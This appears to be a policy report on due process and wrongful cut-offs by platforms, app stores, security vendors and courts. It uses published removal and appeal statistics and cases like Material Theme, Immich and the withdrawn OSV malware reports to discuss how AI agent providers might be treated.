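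Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public, have more duties than other hosting services unless they are small businesses. Article 20 requires them to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision and forbids them to decide those complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

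Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable time and after a warning. The platform must consider the number of offending items, their share of everything the user provided, how serious they were and, if possible, what the user intended. If regulators applied the same test to a booking agent, 12 fraudulent sessions among tens of thousands would count against it much less than 12 out of 20.

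The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects companies that sell to consumers through an intermediary, such as an app store or a marketplace. Under Article 4, an intermediary that restricts or suspends a seller must give its reasons by the time the restriction or suspension takes effect. If it wants to end the whole service, it must normally give reasons 30 days beforehand. It can skip the 30 days if the law requires it to act sooner or if it can show that the seller repeatedly broke its terms. The seller can dispute the facts through an internal complaints process. If the intermediary reverses its decision, it must restore the seller's access without undue delay.

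In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus simplification package. The proposal would keep Article 4 in force until the end of 2032 because other EU laws refer to it.

Neither law fits a model interface well. An interface computes an answer to a request and returns it to one customer. It may store the request temporarily, which gives a provider that has been cut off some basis for calling it a hosting service and demanding reasons under Article 17. But storage is incidental to what the customer pays for, and the interface does not publish anything, so the complaint rights that cover platforms would probably not apply. The Platform-to-Business Regulation covers services that help sellers start transactions with consumers. A model helps the travel agent work but does not introduce it to travellers.

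By contrast, both laws would probably apply to a public catalogue where people find and install agents, because it stores listings, shows them to the public and connects sellers with buyers. If the catalogue removed the travel agent, the agent's provider would lose some new customers but would have a right to be given reasons and to complain. Losing access to the model would stop the agent for everyone, and the provider might then have only its contract to rely on.

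An airline that sells its own flights on its website is neither an intermediary for other sellers nor a host of what its customers write. A marketplace like Amazon's store is a platform, but the duties under Articles 17 and 20 arise when it objects to information that a user provided, and an agent that only reads pages and buys things may have provided nothing to object to.

### WhatsApp and rival assistants

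European competition law can sometimes help where these rules do not. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, the new terms barred companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions, and Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said that the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that people could reach the chatbots in many other ways.

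Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections and said it intended to impose interim measures too. In March Meta offered to let rival assistants back in across Europe for a year if they paid a fee. A high enough fee can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban, so the dispute shifted to how much Meta would charge.

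Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can order interim measures only if it makes a prima facie finding that a company has broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Italian law is similar. The Commission seldom uses this power, and had not used it for 18 years before doing so in 2019.

Interim measures are temporary emergency orders against the company that cut off access. An excluded assistant may lose its users to Meta's assistant before the investigation ends, and a fine several years later would not bring them back. If Meta eventually wins, it will have lost only the cost of carrying some extra traffic while the order was in force, and it can charge for that traffic.

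Meta's terms were a standing ban. Competition law would be much less useful to a single provider suspended over suspected fraud, because it applies to dominant companies and damage to one small firm is not usually damage to competition. In the United States, even a dominant company can usually refuse to deal with its rivals, and the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that the exceptions are narrow.

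### How much process private companies should owe

*Even Under Kind Masters* (Bergmayer, 2018) proposes that American law require dominant platforms to give their users due process, because users depend on them. A customer who dislikes how a small website treats her can go elsewhere, but one who loses an account with a dominant platform may lose her audience or her income, however well-meaning the people who run it. How well this argument applies to an AI travel agent depends on which company cuts it off. The agent can often switch to another model in a few days, but it can't switch to another airline if only one flies to its customer's destination, even if that airline is small nationally.

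In *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure*, Rory Van Loo (2021) points out that the government has long imposed procedures on private companies. Since the 1970s, for instance, American card issuers have had to investigate a customer's complaint about a wrong charge within a fixed time, and they cannot collect the disputed amount until they finish. Card companies still decide most of these disputes themselves. This suggests that a legislature could require a model company to give reasons and meet a deadline without telling it which agents to allow.

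*Deplatforming* (Ganesh Sitaraman, 2023) draws on the older law of railways, telegraph companies and other utilities. These businesses often had a duty to serve everyone, and the law developed rules about when they could refuse a customer. On this view, excluding a user for good cause is an old problem in regulated industries and needs no special theory for the internet. But legislators usually imposed such duties on businesses that had few competitors or that everyone needed, and an AI company with several strong rivals may not fit either description.

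Pattison and colleagues argue for proportional restriction, under which a platform could limit an authorised agent only as far as its reason for doing so requires. For example, an airline could slow down an agent that sends too many requests, or require a label on one that hides its identity. It could ban an agent completely only if milder measures would not address its reason for acting. Reviewers would assess the measure itself, which is easier to observe than the motive behind it. However, if the airline judges whether its own ban is proportionate, the rule does little to limit its present discretion, and if courts judge it, the agent's provider may wait a year for a decision.

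Companies have good reasons to want that discretion. A thief who receives a detailed explanation learns which signal exposed him. Explanations also take time. If the hypothetical platform's staff spent 20 minutes explaining each of its 9,990 wrong flags, they would need 3,330 hours, plus time to explain the correct flags, because they could not yet tell the two apart. The threat of lawsuits may also make a company hesitate to cut off an agent that is emptying bank accounts, and Section 230 is supposed to prevent that hesitation.

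A less obvious drawback is that a model company will be choosier about whom it accepts if removing customers is expensive. A two-person start-up with no track record might then never get access, and nobody would owe it a statement of reasons.

In the United States, such a law could also be challenged as unconstitutional. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that required large social media companies to explain each removal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both laws back to the lower courts without deciding whether they were valid, but it said that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech. An airline that declines a booking is not making that kind of choice, so a duty to explain its decision would probably be easier to defend.

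The objections about cost and secrecy apply much more strongly to some duties than to others. The software that suspends an account can also send a notice giving the rule, the time of the suspicious purchase and an address for a reply, without revealing which signal raised the alarm. Google already promises to tell customers the basis for an immediate suspension if they ask. A full hearing for every flagged account would be far more expensive, and most thieves would not attend. The argument about start-ups also concerns the cost of removing a customer permanently, and requiring a company to review a suspension within a few days adds little to that cost.

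## Wrongful removals in app stores

Apple and Google have removed other companies' software from their app stores for years, and both publish how often they reverse a removal. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because an app removed from a store usually keeps working on phones that already have it, while an agent that loses its model stops working for everyone. But the stores also face fraudsters who return under new names, and they handle far more cases than any of the regulators.

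### How the stores remove an app

Apple checks every app before publishing it, first with software and then with a human reviewer. In 2025 it rejected about 2.1 million of 9.1 million submissions and approved 387,087 after an earlier rejection, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. A developer whose app is rejected mainly loses time.

Apple's software keeps checking published apps for malware, changes in function after approval, and complaints in user reviews. It also uses AI to find apps that closely resemble one another, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Human specialists then decide whether to remove a flagged app and can refer hard cases to Apple's App Review Board, according to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under the EU's Digital Services Act.

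Apple publishes no error rates for its software because people make the final decisions. This is a weak reason, because if the specialists nearly always agree with a flag, they will repeat most of the software's mistakes. They may also have little time for each decision. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* calculates that Apple took roughly 17,000 measures per moderator in the EU in the first half of 2026. That is about 130 per working day, or one every three to four minutes. However, many concerned user reviews or customers' accounts, and a moderator can probably deal with some in batches.

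On Google Play, software can remove an app without a human decision. Google can also take down all of a developer's apps but let her republish them once she has fixed the violations. Several suspended apps, or one egregious violation, can lead Google to terminate the developer's account. She then loses every app, along with its users, statistics and ratings, and cannot publish new ones.

In both stores, a developer appeals to the company that made the decision. Since 28 January 2026, developers have had 180 days to appeal the termination of a Play account. Google's *Account termination appeal time limit* justifies the deadline by noting that nearly all successful appeals finish within six months.

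### The published figures

The table compares Apple's latest figures with those in its *2022 App Store Transparency Report*, the company's first. The middle column comes from iClarified (2025), except the number of apps removed, which comes from Surfshark's *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps removed | 186,195 | about 82,500 | 166,899 |
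| Removals appealed | 18,412 | 26,224 | 26,305 |
| Apps restored on appeal | 616 | 421 | 423 |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Restored apps as a share of removals | 0.33% | 0.51% | 0.25% |
| Developer accounts terminated | 428,487 | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Terminations appealed | 3,338 | 8,132 | 10,127 |
| Accounts restored on appeal | 159 | 225 | 499 |
| Overturn rate | 4.8% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
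| Restored accounts as a share of terminations | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.26% |

Apple's removals doubled between 2024 and 2025, but appeals and restorations hardly changed, so the share of removals that Apple reversed halved. This is more likely because many of the 2025 removals were of a kind that few developers contest than because Apple became twice as accurate. Apple removed 72,271 apps for being outdated, and developers who have abandoned an app have little reason to appeal. In 2022, outdated apps made up 80% of all removals.

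The account figures changed in the opposite way, as Apple terminated fewer than half as many accounts in 2025 as in 2022, but three times as many developers appealed. If only developers with strong cases had appealed in 2022, the overturn rate should have fallen as more developers appealed. The rate was almost the same in 2025, which suggests that some developers with good cases in 2022 never appealed. This evidence is weak because the kinds of accounts Apple terminated may have changed, and the rate dipped in 2024.

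Apple says its overturn rates are low because most appeals come from developers it removed for fraud or illegality. That is plausible, but Apple itself made the finding of fraud, and an honest developer would be disputing that finding.

Google reinstated far more developers than Apple. Surfshark, citing Google's annual report, says Google terminated about 126,000 accounts in 2025 and reinstated over 12,500, up from about 1,500 reinstatements in 2024. Reinstatements in 2025 equaled about 10% of terminations, nearly 40 times Apple's share. This could be because Google makes more mistakes than Apple or because it is more willing to correct them.

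In the EU, Google took 3.7 million actions on Play in the first half of 2025, and its software detected 99.8% of the violations, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Most of these actions were for spam or inappropriate or unhelpful content, and only 6,445 restricted an account. Google reversed 7,179 decisions after complaints and upheld 17,513, an overturn rate of 29%. The reversals were about 0.2% of all its actions.

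Apple's overturn rate in the EU depends heavily on which complaints are counted. In the first half of 2026, Apple changed its decision in 32% of complaints about removed or restricted content, 20 times its worldwide overturn rate for apps in 2025. But the EU figure also covers content such as deleted user reviews, so it is not a developer's chance of getting an app back. For closed accounts, Apple reversed eight of 370 decisions (2.2%), and the median case took three weeks.

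### What an overturn rate leaves out

Suppose a store removes 100,000 apps in a year, developers appeal 2,000 of the removals, and the store reverses 800. The store's true error rate is unknown, because nobody has reviewed the other 98,000 removals. A critic could still present the 40% overturn rate on appeal as the error rate, and the store could respond that it reversed only 0.8% of all its removals.

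Some of those developers probably knew they had broken the rules. Others may have missed the email or decided that a small app was not worth the trouble. Some may have feared annoying a company they depend on. Google has promised Britain's competition regulator that it will not treat a UK developer worse solely for complaining or appealing, which suggests that this fear is common enough to need addressing.

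Google Shopping, where merchants list products, has a gap like the one in the example. In the first half of 2025, Google overturned 71% of the automated decisions that merchants in the EU appealed. But they appealed fewer than seven in every 10,000 decisions, so Google reversed less than 0.05% of the total.

The 1,200 unsuccessful appeals may also include mistakes, because a second reviewer who sees the same evidence can easily repeat the first one's error. Rulings by the EU's outside dispute bodies provide a little evidence of this. These bodies hear a case only after the developer has appealed to Google, according to ADR Center's *App removed from Google Play or developer account terminated*. In the first half of 2025, they decided 11 disputes about Play and ruled against Google in six. The sample is tiny, and the developers who persisted may have had unusually strong cases. Google followed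 none of the six rulings, which were not binding, and the median case took 86 days.

The 800 reversals may not all have corrected mistakes, either. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers 48 complaints from businesses in the EU, five of which succeeded. In three of those, the developer had supplied information to address a violation, so Apple's original decision may have been right. The other two look much more like false positives, because Apple had flagged the developers' accounts for termination but changed its mind after investigating.

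A random audit would replace much of this guesswork. The store could pick 400 of the 98,000 unappealed removals at random and give them to reviewers who don't know why the apps were removed. If the reviewers found 20 mistakes, the store could estimate that 5% of unappealed removals, or 4,900, were wrong. Adding the 800 reversals gives 5,700 mistakes, an overall error rate of 5.7%, though with a sample of 400 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. By this estimate, appeals corrected only about one mistake in seven.

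The auditors should also check some of the 1,200 refused appeals, because this estimate treats those refusals as correct. They need better evidence than the original reviewers had, including the developer's records.

Google already does something similar for Maps. People checked a random sample of user contributions and judged the software's decision correct 88% of the time, with a margin of 81% to 92%. Successful complaints about Maps amounted to only 3% of Google's actions there. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the 12% of wrong decisions includes bad contributions that the software allowed. But anyone relying on complaints alone would probably have overestimated the system's accuracy. Accuracy in the sample also varied by language, from 72% in Maltese to 94% in Norwegian. A platform could use the same method to find out whether its detector is less accurate for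 some agents, such as those that run on rented servers.

### Disputed removals

On the night of 3 August 2026, Apple removed the messaging app Telegram from its store after finding child sexual abuse material on it. Apple restored the app within hours, once Telegram had deleted the material and banned the user responsible (Kanchwala, *Apple Briefly Pulls Telegram From App Store Over Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, complained that Apple had acted before contacting his team (Combs, 2026, *Telegram's Durov says 'extortionists' pushed Apple to remove messaging platform*). He blamed a "takedown extortionist" who, by his account, planted the material and then reported it anonymously (Washenko, 2026, *Telegram CEO says 'takedown extortionist' was responsible for the app being briefly delisted*).

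Apple was right that the material was on Telegram, but removing the whole app may have been too broad a response. The removal stopped new downloads but did not delete the material, which only Telegram could do. An urgent message giving Telegram one hour to delete it might have worked just as quickly. If Durov is right, one planted post was enough to get an entire app removed, which gave extortionists a reason to try again.

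Apple removed Freecash, an app that rewards people for trying other companies' apps, on 13 April 2026 without advance notice. Google Play also removed it but reinstated it on 6 May after a review, according to PPC Land's *Freecash returns to Google Play after review, Apple reinstatement pending*. Two days later, the app was still missing from Apple's store. This difference doesn't prove that Apple was wrong, since the developer may have changed something to satisfy Google.

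Developers whose accounts are terminated often complain that they can't tell what they did wrong. In August 2023 Apple removed an app by Viktor Seraleev and cited section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, the fraud clause, without naming the conduct or the app that had broken it. Seraleev suspected that someone had bought fake reviews for his apps to get him banned. *Developer Accounts Removed* (Tsai, 2026) recounts that he appealed, but Apple closed the account and told him the decision was final. A commenter on that post says Seraleev now advises other developers on getting apps approved and claims to have a personal manager at the App Store. If so, he evidently regained access by some means other than the appeal.

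Tsai also quotes a developer who had never submitted an app and lost an account after about two years of using it only to read documentation and download software resources. Such accounts may be common among those Apple terminates, because in 2025 its fraud enforcement closed 192,702 accounts but removed only 90,608 apps. Catching a fraudster before the first app appears is a success, but an honest developer with no apps has no customers or sales record to cite in an appeal.

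These accounts come mostly from the developers, who have an incentive to leave out unfavorable facts. They are good evidence that the notices were uninformative, but much weaker evidence that the terminations were wrong.

### Bans by association

A developer can also lose an account because of what somebody else did. In 2022, Apple's most common reason for terminating a developer was a connection to another terminated account. When Google terminates an account on Play, it also permanently suspends any related developer accounts.

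These rules help the stores catch banned fraudsters who open new accounts. But honest developers can have linked accounts too, for example when a freelancer works for two companies or an employee moves from one company to another.

*Google Play Account Terminated After App Transfer Between Personal and Organization Accounts*, a developer's forum post, describes how a company lost its account after moving a financial app between accounts it says it controlled. The company made the last move because Google had begun to require organisation accounts for financial apps, and Google had approved every transfer. The developer suspected that Google's software had mistaken the moves for an attempt to avoid enforcement, and was preparing an appeal with documents showing that the company had always owned the app. The post gives only one side of the story, but it shows how a transfer made to comply with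 Google's rules could look like an attempt to evade them.

A ban by association also carries over any mistake in the first ban, and a chain of such bans can reach a developer who has never heard of the first one. If a store is 95% sure that the first account was fraudulent and 90% sure of each link in the chain, it should be 85.5% sure about the second account and about 77% sure about the third, assuming the possible errors are independent.

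If the first developer wins an appeal, the store should therefore reopen the linked accounts without waiting for their owners to ask. Google's deadline makes this more important, because if the first appeal succeeds in the seventh month, a linked developer whose best evidence is that result will have missed the deadline.

The same problem would arise for AI agents if a platform treated two providers as one because they shared a contractor or rented servers from the same company.

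### The stores' defence

Apple and Google argue that the amount of fraud requires them to act on this scale. Apple estimates that it stopped $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions in 2025. It also rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments and closed 40.4 million customer accounts for fraud and abuse (Apple, 2026). That year, Google kept over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies off Play and banned more than 80,000 developers who had tried to publish harmful apps.

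These are large benefits, and a store would lose some of them if it heard every developer before acting. But the figures can't show how accurate the stores are, because the stores decide what counts as fraud. If Apple terminates an honest developer for fraud, it adds that account to its count of fraudulent accounts.

These figures can give a rough idea of how much proof a termination needs. If terminating developers had prevented the whole $2.2 billion in fraud, each of the 193,035 terminations would have averted about $11,600 on average. The real average must be lower, since closing customers' accounts also prevented fraud. Using $11,600, the break-even formula gives a threshold of about 4% for a developer with no apps who would lose $500 worth of time if terminated by mistake. The threshold rises to about 97% for a business that would lose $400,000, roughly what the commenter said Seraleev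 was making in a year.

An established app could steal far more than the average, which would lower that second threshold. Even so, a flag that justifies closing an empty account will seldom justify terminating a working business's account. While it investigates the business, a store could hold the developer's payments and stop new downloads, and terminate the account only if it finds the stronger evidence.

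## False positives in malware blocking and takedowns

A mistaken malware verdict can spread from one security company to others because they share lists, license one another's detection software and look at one another's results. Within days, companies that have never examined a harmless program may block it. A wrongful removal from an app store usually affects only that store.

### How one flag becomes many

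Google maintains Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous websites that most major browsers use, so a single listing can block a site in many browsers. Brennan (2022), in *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing*, describes finding his small social network, snake.club, on the list. After a friend sent him a picture of the warning, he found the same block in Firefox, on his own phone and on iPhones. But because the browsers all relied on Google, he had only one company to persuade.

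False positives are harder to correct when antivirus vendors copy each other's verdicts. *Spotlight on security*, an article by the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, describes a "snowball effect" in which one product wrongly flags a file and others copy the detection. Vendors can see each other's verdicts on VirusTotal, a free service that scans files with most of the world's antivirus engines. The laboratory also credits VirusTotal with reducing false positives, because developers can use it to share their files with vendors. But when the laboratory reports a false alarm to vendors, some reply that the file must be malware because other products detect it. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) calls this "copycat behaviour" and reports seeing more of it.

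The same report lists every false alarm from a test of 20 products in March 2026. Fifteen of them flagged one harmless package, Thinkgrinder. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent verdicts would be, because the 15 products use at most eight separate detection engines. Four use Bitdefender's, three use Avira's and three use Avast's. Even those eight engines may not be independent, since Avira's name for the supposed malware closely resembles Avast's. They may also have made the same mistake separately, if Thinkgrinder happens to look like malware.

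The developer of a wrongly flagged program would have to appeal to many companies. A vendor that accepts its mistake typically issues an update that reaches its own users automatically, according to text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026). A correction by Bitdefender might take longer to reach products that use its engine under license, and it would not reach a company that had merely copied its verdict.

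### What the laboratory tests measure

AV-Comparatives collects clean files independently of the vendors, then scans and runs them in the same way as malware. It counts several alarms on one application as a single false alarm, and it leaves out extinct files and dubious tools such as programs for cracking software licences. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) reports the March results alongside each product's performance against 10,000 malware samples. The products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each, with an average of 14.

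| Product | False alarms | Malware samples missed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 7 |
| Trend Micro | 8 | 91 |
| Avast | 9 | 3 |
| F-Secure | 19 | 2 |
| Malwarebytes | 23 | 41 |
| Panda | 54 | 83 |

Products that raised more false alarms in these results did not consistently catch more malware, although a vendor can catch more by flagging anything unfamiliar. Panda had by far the most false alarms and still missed more malware than every product except Trend Micro. F-Secure caught one more sample than Kaspersky and raised 17 more false alarms. A better detector can reduce both errors, so a platform that wrongly blocks many agents can't assume that those mistakes are necessary for safety.

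The laboratory reports the number of false alarms but not how many clean files it used, so readers can't calculate a percentage. *VB100 Methodology*, from the rival laboratory Virus Bulletin, specifies 100,000 clean files, so 54 false alarms in that test would be a rate of 0.054%.

False positive rates in everyday use differ from those in laboratory tests for several reasons. As of 2018, AV-Comparatives' clean set contained a larger share of new and popular files than ordinary computers do. This probably makes the products look better than they are, because vendors are more likely to have already approved a popular file. But most false alarms fall on files with fewer than a hundred users, so a typical customer may never encounter one. A laboratory can also easily miss the worst mistakes, because if a product flags a file with a million users, the vendor will probably hear about it and fix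 it before the next test. In April 2010, one vendor's update identified a Windows system file as malware and sent computers into endless restarts.

Antivirus tests give vendors a reason to avoid false positives. AV-Comparatives lowers the award of any product with more than ten false alarms, and eight of the 20 products lost a higher award for this reason in March. The vendor therefore shares some of the harm when it blocks somebody else's program. An independent laboratory could similarly run agents known to be harmless on each platform and publish how many were blocked.

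### Material Theme

Material Theme changes the colours of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software. On 26 February 2025 Microsoft removed it from the extension marketplace, uninstalled it from users' computers and banned its developer, Mattia Astorino. The theme had nearly 4 million installations, and all his extensions together had more than 13 million, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*. The number of users is probably smaller, since one person can install an extension several times.

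Two outside researchers had reported the theme to Microsoft. The official reason for removal was that its code was heavily obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) and included a utility for starting other programs, which is suspicious in something that only changes colours. But *VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware* (Huli, 2025) relays innocent explanations from other programmers. Astorino was developing a paid version and may have wanted to hide how it worked, and the utility appeared to belong to a harmless script for building the extension. Nobody had shown the theme contacting a malicious server or stealing anything.

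Microsoft said at the time that its own researchers had confirmed the report and found more suspicious code. That was a weak second check, because they examined the same hard-to-read code as the first researchers. Astorino could have given them a readable version, but he says Microsoft never contacted him before or after the ban.

The accusation spread the next day. *A Wolf in Dark Mode* (2025), a report by the security company Koi, stated that the theme contained malicious code in a dependency, a piece of outside software it relied on. *Malicious Code Found in VSCode Extensions* (2025), an alert from the United Arab Emirates government's Cyber Security Council, also said that researchers had identified malicious code. Koi and the council both published without waiting for Astorino's account.

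Microsoft restored Astorino's account and extensions after two weeks and apologised on 12 March. "In the interest of safety, we moved fast and we messed up," wrote Scott Hanselman, a vice president. He said the themes had set off several internal malware indicators and the investigation had reached the wrong conclusion. Microsoft promised to improve its scanners and clarify its policy on obfuscated code. Koi updated its report to welcome the restoration but still called the dependency malicious. One of the original researchers said that Astorino had meant no harm and that Microsoft had moved too fast.

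Disabling the theme may still have been the right decision. Suppose losing it cost each of 4 million users 50 cents in wasted time, or $2 million in total, while real malware would have done $1,000 of damage to each of 40,000 computers (1% of the total), or $40 million. Disabling the theme would then be justified if the probability of malware was above about 5%, and the evidence was arguably that strong. The evidence did not justify banning everything else Astorino had published, and Microsoft could have asked him for his code on the first day. Huli agrees with the removal but thinks Microsoft should have stressed that it was still investigating. Once the theme was gone from users' computers, a public statement about "malicious intent" did nothing to protect them.

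In June, Microsoft (2025) advised developers that readable code is much less likely to trigger a false positive. Telling criminals that obfuscated code raises suspicion does not help them much, because if they stop obfuscating their code, investigators can read it.

### Immich

Immich is free software for storing photos on one's own server. In October 2025, Google Safe Browsing marked all the project's websites under immich.cloud as dangerous. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) is the project's account. According to Google's notice, some pages tried to trick visitors into installing unwanted software or revealing personal information. The pages Google listed were temporary copies of Immich, including their login screens, that the developers used for testing.

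Google had not explained its reasoning, so the team could only guess that it had mistaken these copies for imitations of Immich's demonstration site. The flags on a few test pages also blocked every other site on the domain, including the team's internal tools. A server that supplied maps to Immich users apparently kept working, because their browsers contacted it in the background. The post doesn't give the number of people who saw the warning, but some users reported that their own copies of Immich had been flagged too.

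The team waited a few days for the warning to go away, then requested a review, which required a Google account. On the form, Google asked how the team had fixed the problem and warned that requesting another review without fixing it would lead to longer reviews. Like the model companies' contracts, the form was written on the assumption that the person appealing had something to fix. The team replied that the sites were its own, and Google cleared the domain in a day or two.

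The domain was flagged again as soon as the developers created another test copy. Google had corrected the earlier flag but evidently not its cause. The developers planned to move their test sites to a separate domain so that another flag would do less damage. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* later reported that they had abandoned the old addresses. Google acknowledges that its lists can misidentify a safe site. If Google clears a site after a review, it should also record why the site was safe so that the same software doesn't flag it again.

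### Agent tools in a shared malware database

A similar mistake affected AI agents' tools in May 2026. Most software includes packages that other people have published, and many security programs check those packages against OSV, a public database of security flaws and malware. On 26 May, OSV withdrew 157 malware reports from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's automated security scanner. daily.dev's *OSV withdraws 157 malware reports after automated false positives* says the reported packages included many AI tools and MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services such as a calendar or a database.

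The most prominent package was FastAPI, which programmers use to build web interfaces. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) reported that a new release had added an undocumented dependency called fastar, and warned that whoever controlled fastar could run code on a very large number of computers. That is true of almost any dependency of a popular package, and it is not evidence that anyone had done so. OSV's *MAL-2026-4771* (2026) argued that a release of Strawberry GraphQL must differ from the legitimate project because it used a different dependency, but the legitimate project could have changed its own dependencies.

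The FastAPI report entered the shared collection at 05:52 UTC on 26 May, and OSV withdrew it at 13:04, about seven hours later. By then, such reports had spread to security scanners and automated systems that build software. Commit's *FastAPI Was Flagged as Malware Last Week. It Wasn't* says that some of those systems stopped working, though Commit was promoting a competing detection method. Corgea's *Malicious code in strawberry-graphql (PyPI)* (2026) reproduced Amazon's text under the label "CRITICAL PyPI Malware". Gooding, in *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*, adds that developers had to prove their projects were not compromised.

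In the podcast *OSV false positives, Crowdstrike takedown of Glassworm infra* (Gile and McCarty), McCarty says that Amazon blamed new detection rules that flagged packages too quickly. Those rules may have had little history on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, which hosts both FastAPI and Strawberry. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, Inspector had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm, the JavaScript equivalent, by 13 May, but only 12 on PyPI. A good record on npm was not much reason to let the software publish malware reports about PyPI packages without a person checking them. daily.dev says that nobody checked them, though McCarty thinks it is unclear what checks Amazon and OSV made.

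Some of the 157 packages whose reports Amazon withdrew really were malware, and Amazon began to restore those reports. One withdrawn report, OSV's *MAL-2026-4628* (2026), concerned an agent package called open-agents-ai, but the withdrawal alone doesn't prove that the package was safe. The mass withdrawal was probably sensible because the false reports were spreading quickly, but someone still had to check each package afterwards.

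Anyone who copies a verdict from a shared database should therefore also copy its withdrawal. An agent platform could record which entry led it to block a tool and recheck that entry every hour. If OSV withdrew the entry, the platform would restore the tool unless it had its own evidence against the tool. Without these checks, the tool's developer would have to find every platform that had blocked it and appeal to each one.

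### When a judge hears only one side

In the cases above, companies acted without a court order. A company or government agency can instead ask a court for an order without telling the people it will affect, usually to avoid warning criminals. Two older cases show what a judge can miss in such a request.

In June 2014, Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that criminals were using No-IP to control malware. No-IP gives people fixed web addresses for devices whose network addresses keep changing, such as home security cameras. Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 malicious No-IP addresses. Without hearing from No-IP, the judge gave Microsoft control of more than 20 of its domains. Microsoft was supposed to block the malicious addresses and let traffic to the others through.

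When Microsoft took over No-IP's domains on 30 June, about four million addresses stopped working, according to reports at the time. On those figures, fewer than one in 200 was malicious. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service the next morning. No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic and that customers were still offline. It also said Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious addresses. No-IP had its domains back by 3 July, and the companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly taken part in the malware operation.

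In February 2011, US officials seized ten domains in an operation against child sexual abuse material, using warrants from a federal judge. One was mooo.com, whose owner let other people create websites under it, such as example.mooo.com. According to widely repeated reports, the seizure replaced about 84,000 of these sites with a government notice about child pornography. The domain came back after about two days, but some visitors saw the notice for longer because internet providers had stored the wrong address. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that it had seized a higher-level domain by mistake, but a small business's customers had already seen the accusation on its website.

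| Case | Who approved the action | Number affected | Time until correction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Theme | Microsoft | Nearly 4 million installations of the main theme | Two weeks | Restoration, apology, promised changes |
| Immich | Google | Every site on the domain | A day or two after the request | Flag removed, then repeated |
| FastAPI report | Amazon and OSV | Unknown | About seven hours after import | Report withdrawn |
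| No-IP | A judge, on Microsoft's evidence | About 4 million addresses | About three days | Domains returned, settlement |
| mooo.com | A judge, on the government's evidence | About 84,000 sites | About two days | Domain returned, error acknowledged |

The judges did not prevent these errors. They seem to have had good evidence that somebody was using No-IP and mooo.com for crimes, but the mistakes were in how much to cut off and how. In the Nevada case, only No-IP could easily have explained how much traffic Microsoft would have to handle, and it wasn't in court. The companies acting alone instead misidentified harmless software or websites as dangerous. These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show whether judges or companies make more mistakes overall.

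Court approval has other advantages. Under the federal rules, a party seeking a temporary restraining order without notice must swear to specific facts showing immediate and irreparable harm, and its lawyer must explain why the other side should not be told. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. No-IP therefore knew who had accused it, on what evidence and where to object. Astorino had none of these guarantees, though he could complain in public and his theme was famous enough for people to listen.

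A company can also act against criminals' systems without publishing its legal basis. In May 2026 Google, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted the network behind GlassWorm, malware aimed at software developers. Gile and McCarty welcomed the operation but could not find out what legal authority the three had relied on, and CrowdStrike declined to comment. If the operation had disabled an innocent customer's rented server, that customer might not have known whom to ask to restore it.

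A judge who hears only one side could still ask how many other people share the domain, whether the applicant has tested its equipment, and why the domain's owner can't be trusted to block the bad addresses. The answers would probably have led to a narrower order in both old cases. Before cutting off a whole agent provider, a platform could require its staff to answer similar questions, which would take minutes rather than days.

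### What slow removal costs

Malware also does damage while people check the evidence. After forge-jsx, a malicious npm package that gave attackers remote control of computers, was removed, the campaign returned immediately, with 22 new versions between 4 and 26 May, according to Cloudsmith's *Cloud Native Digest May 2026* (2026). The malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets and took data from extensions in more than 21 browsers. It could also upgrade itself, so someone who installed an early version could later receive more dangerous features without doing anything.

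Cloudsmith doesn't give the number of victims, so we can't compare their losses with those from the false OSV reports. But the stolen data was still going to the same server as before, which was a reason to act quickly and to disable the server as well as remove the package. Removing each version of the package stopped new installations of that version. Disabling the server would also have cut the attackers off from some of the data on computers they had already infected.

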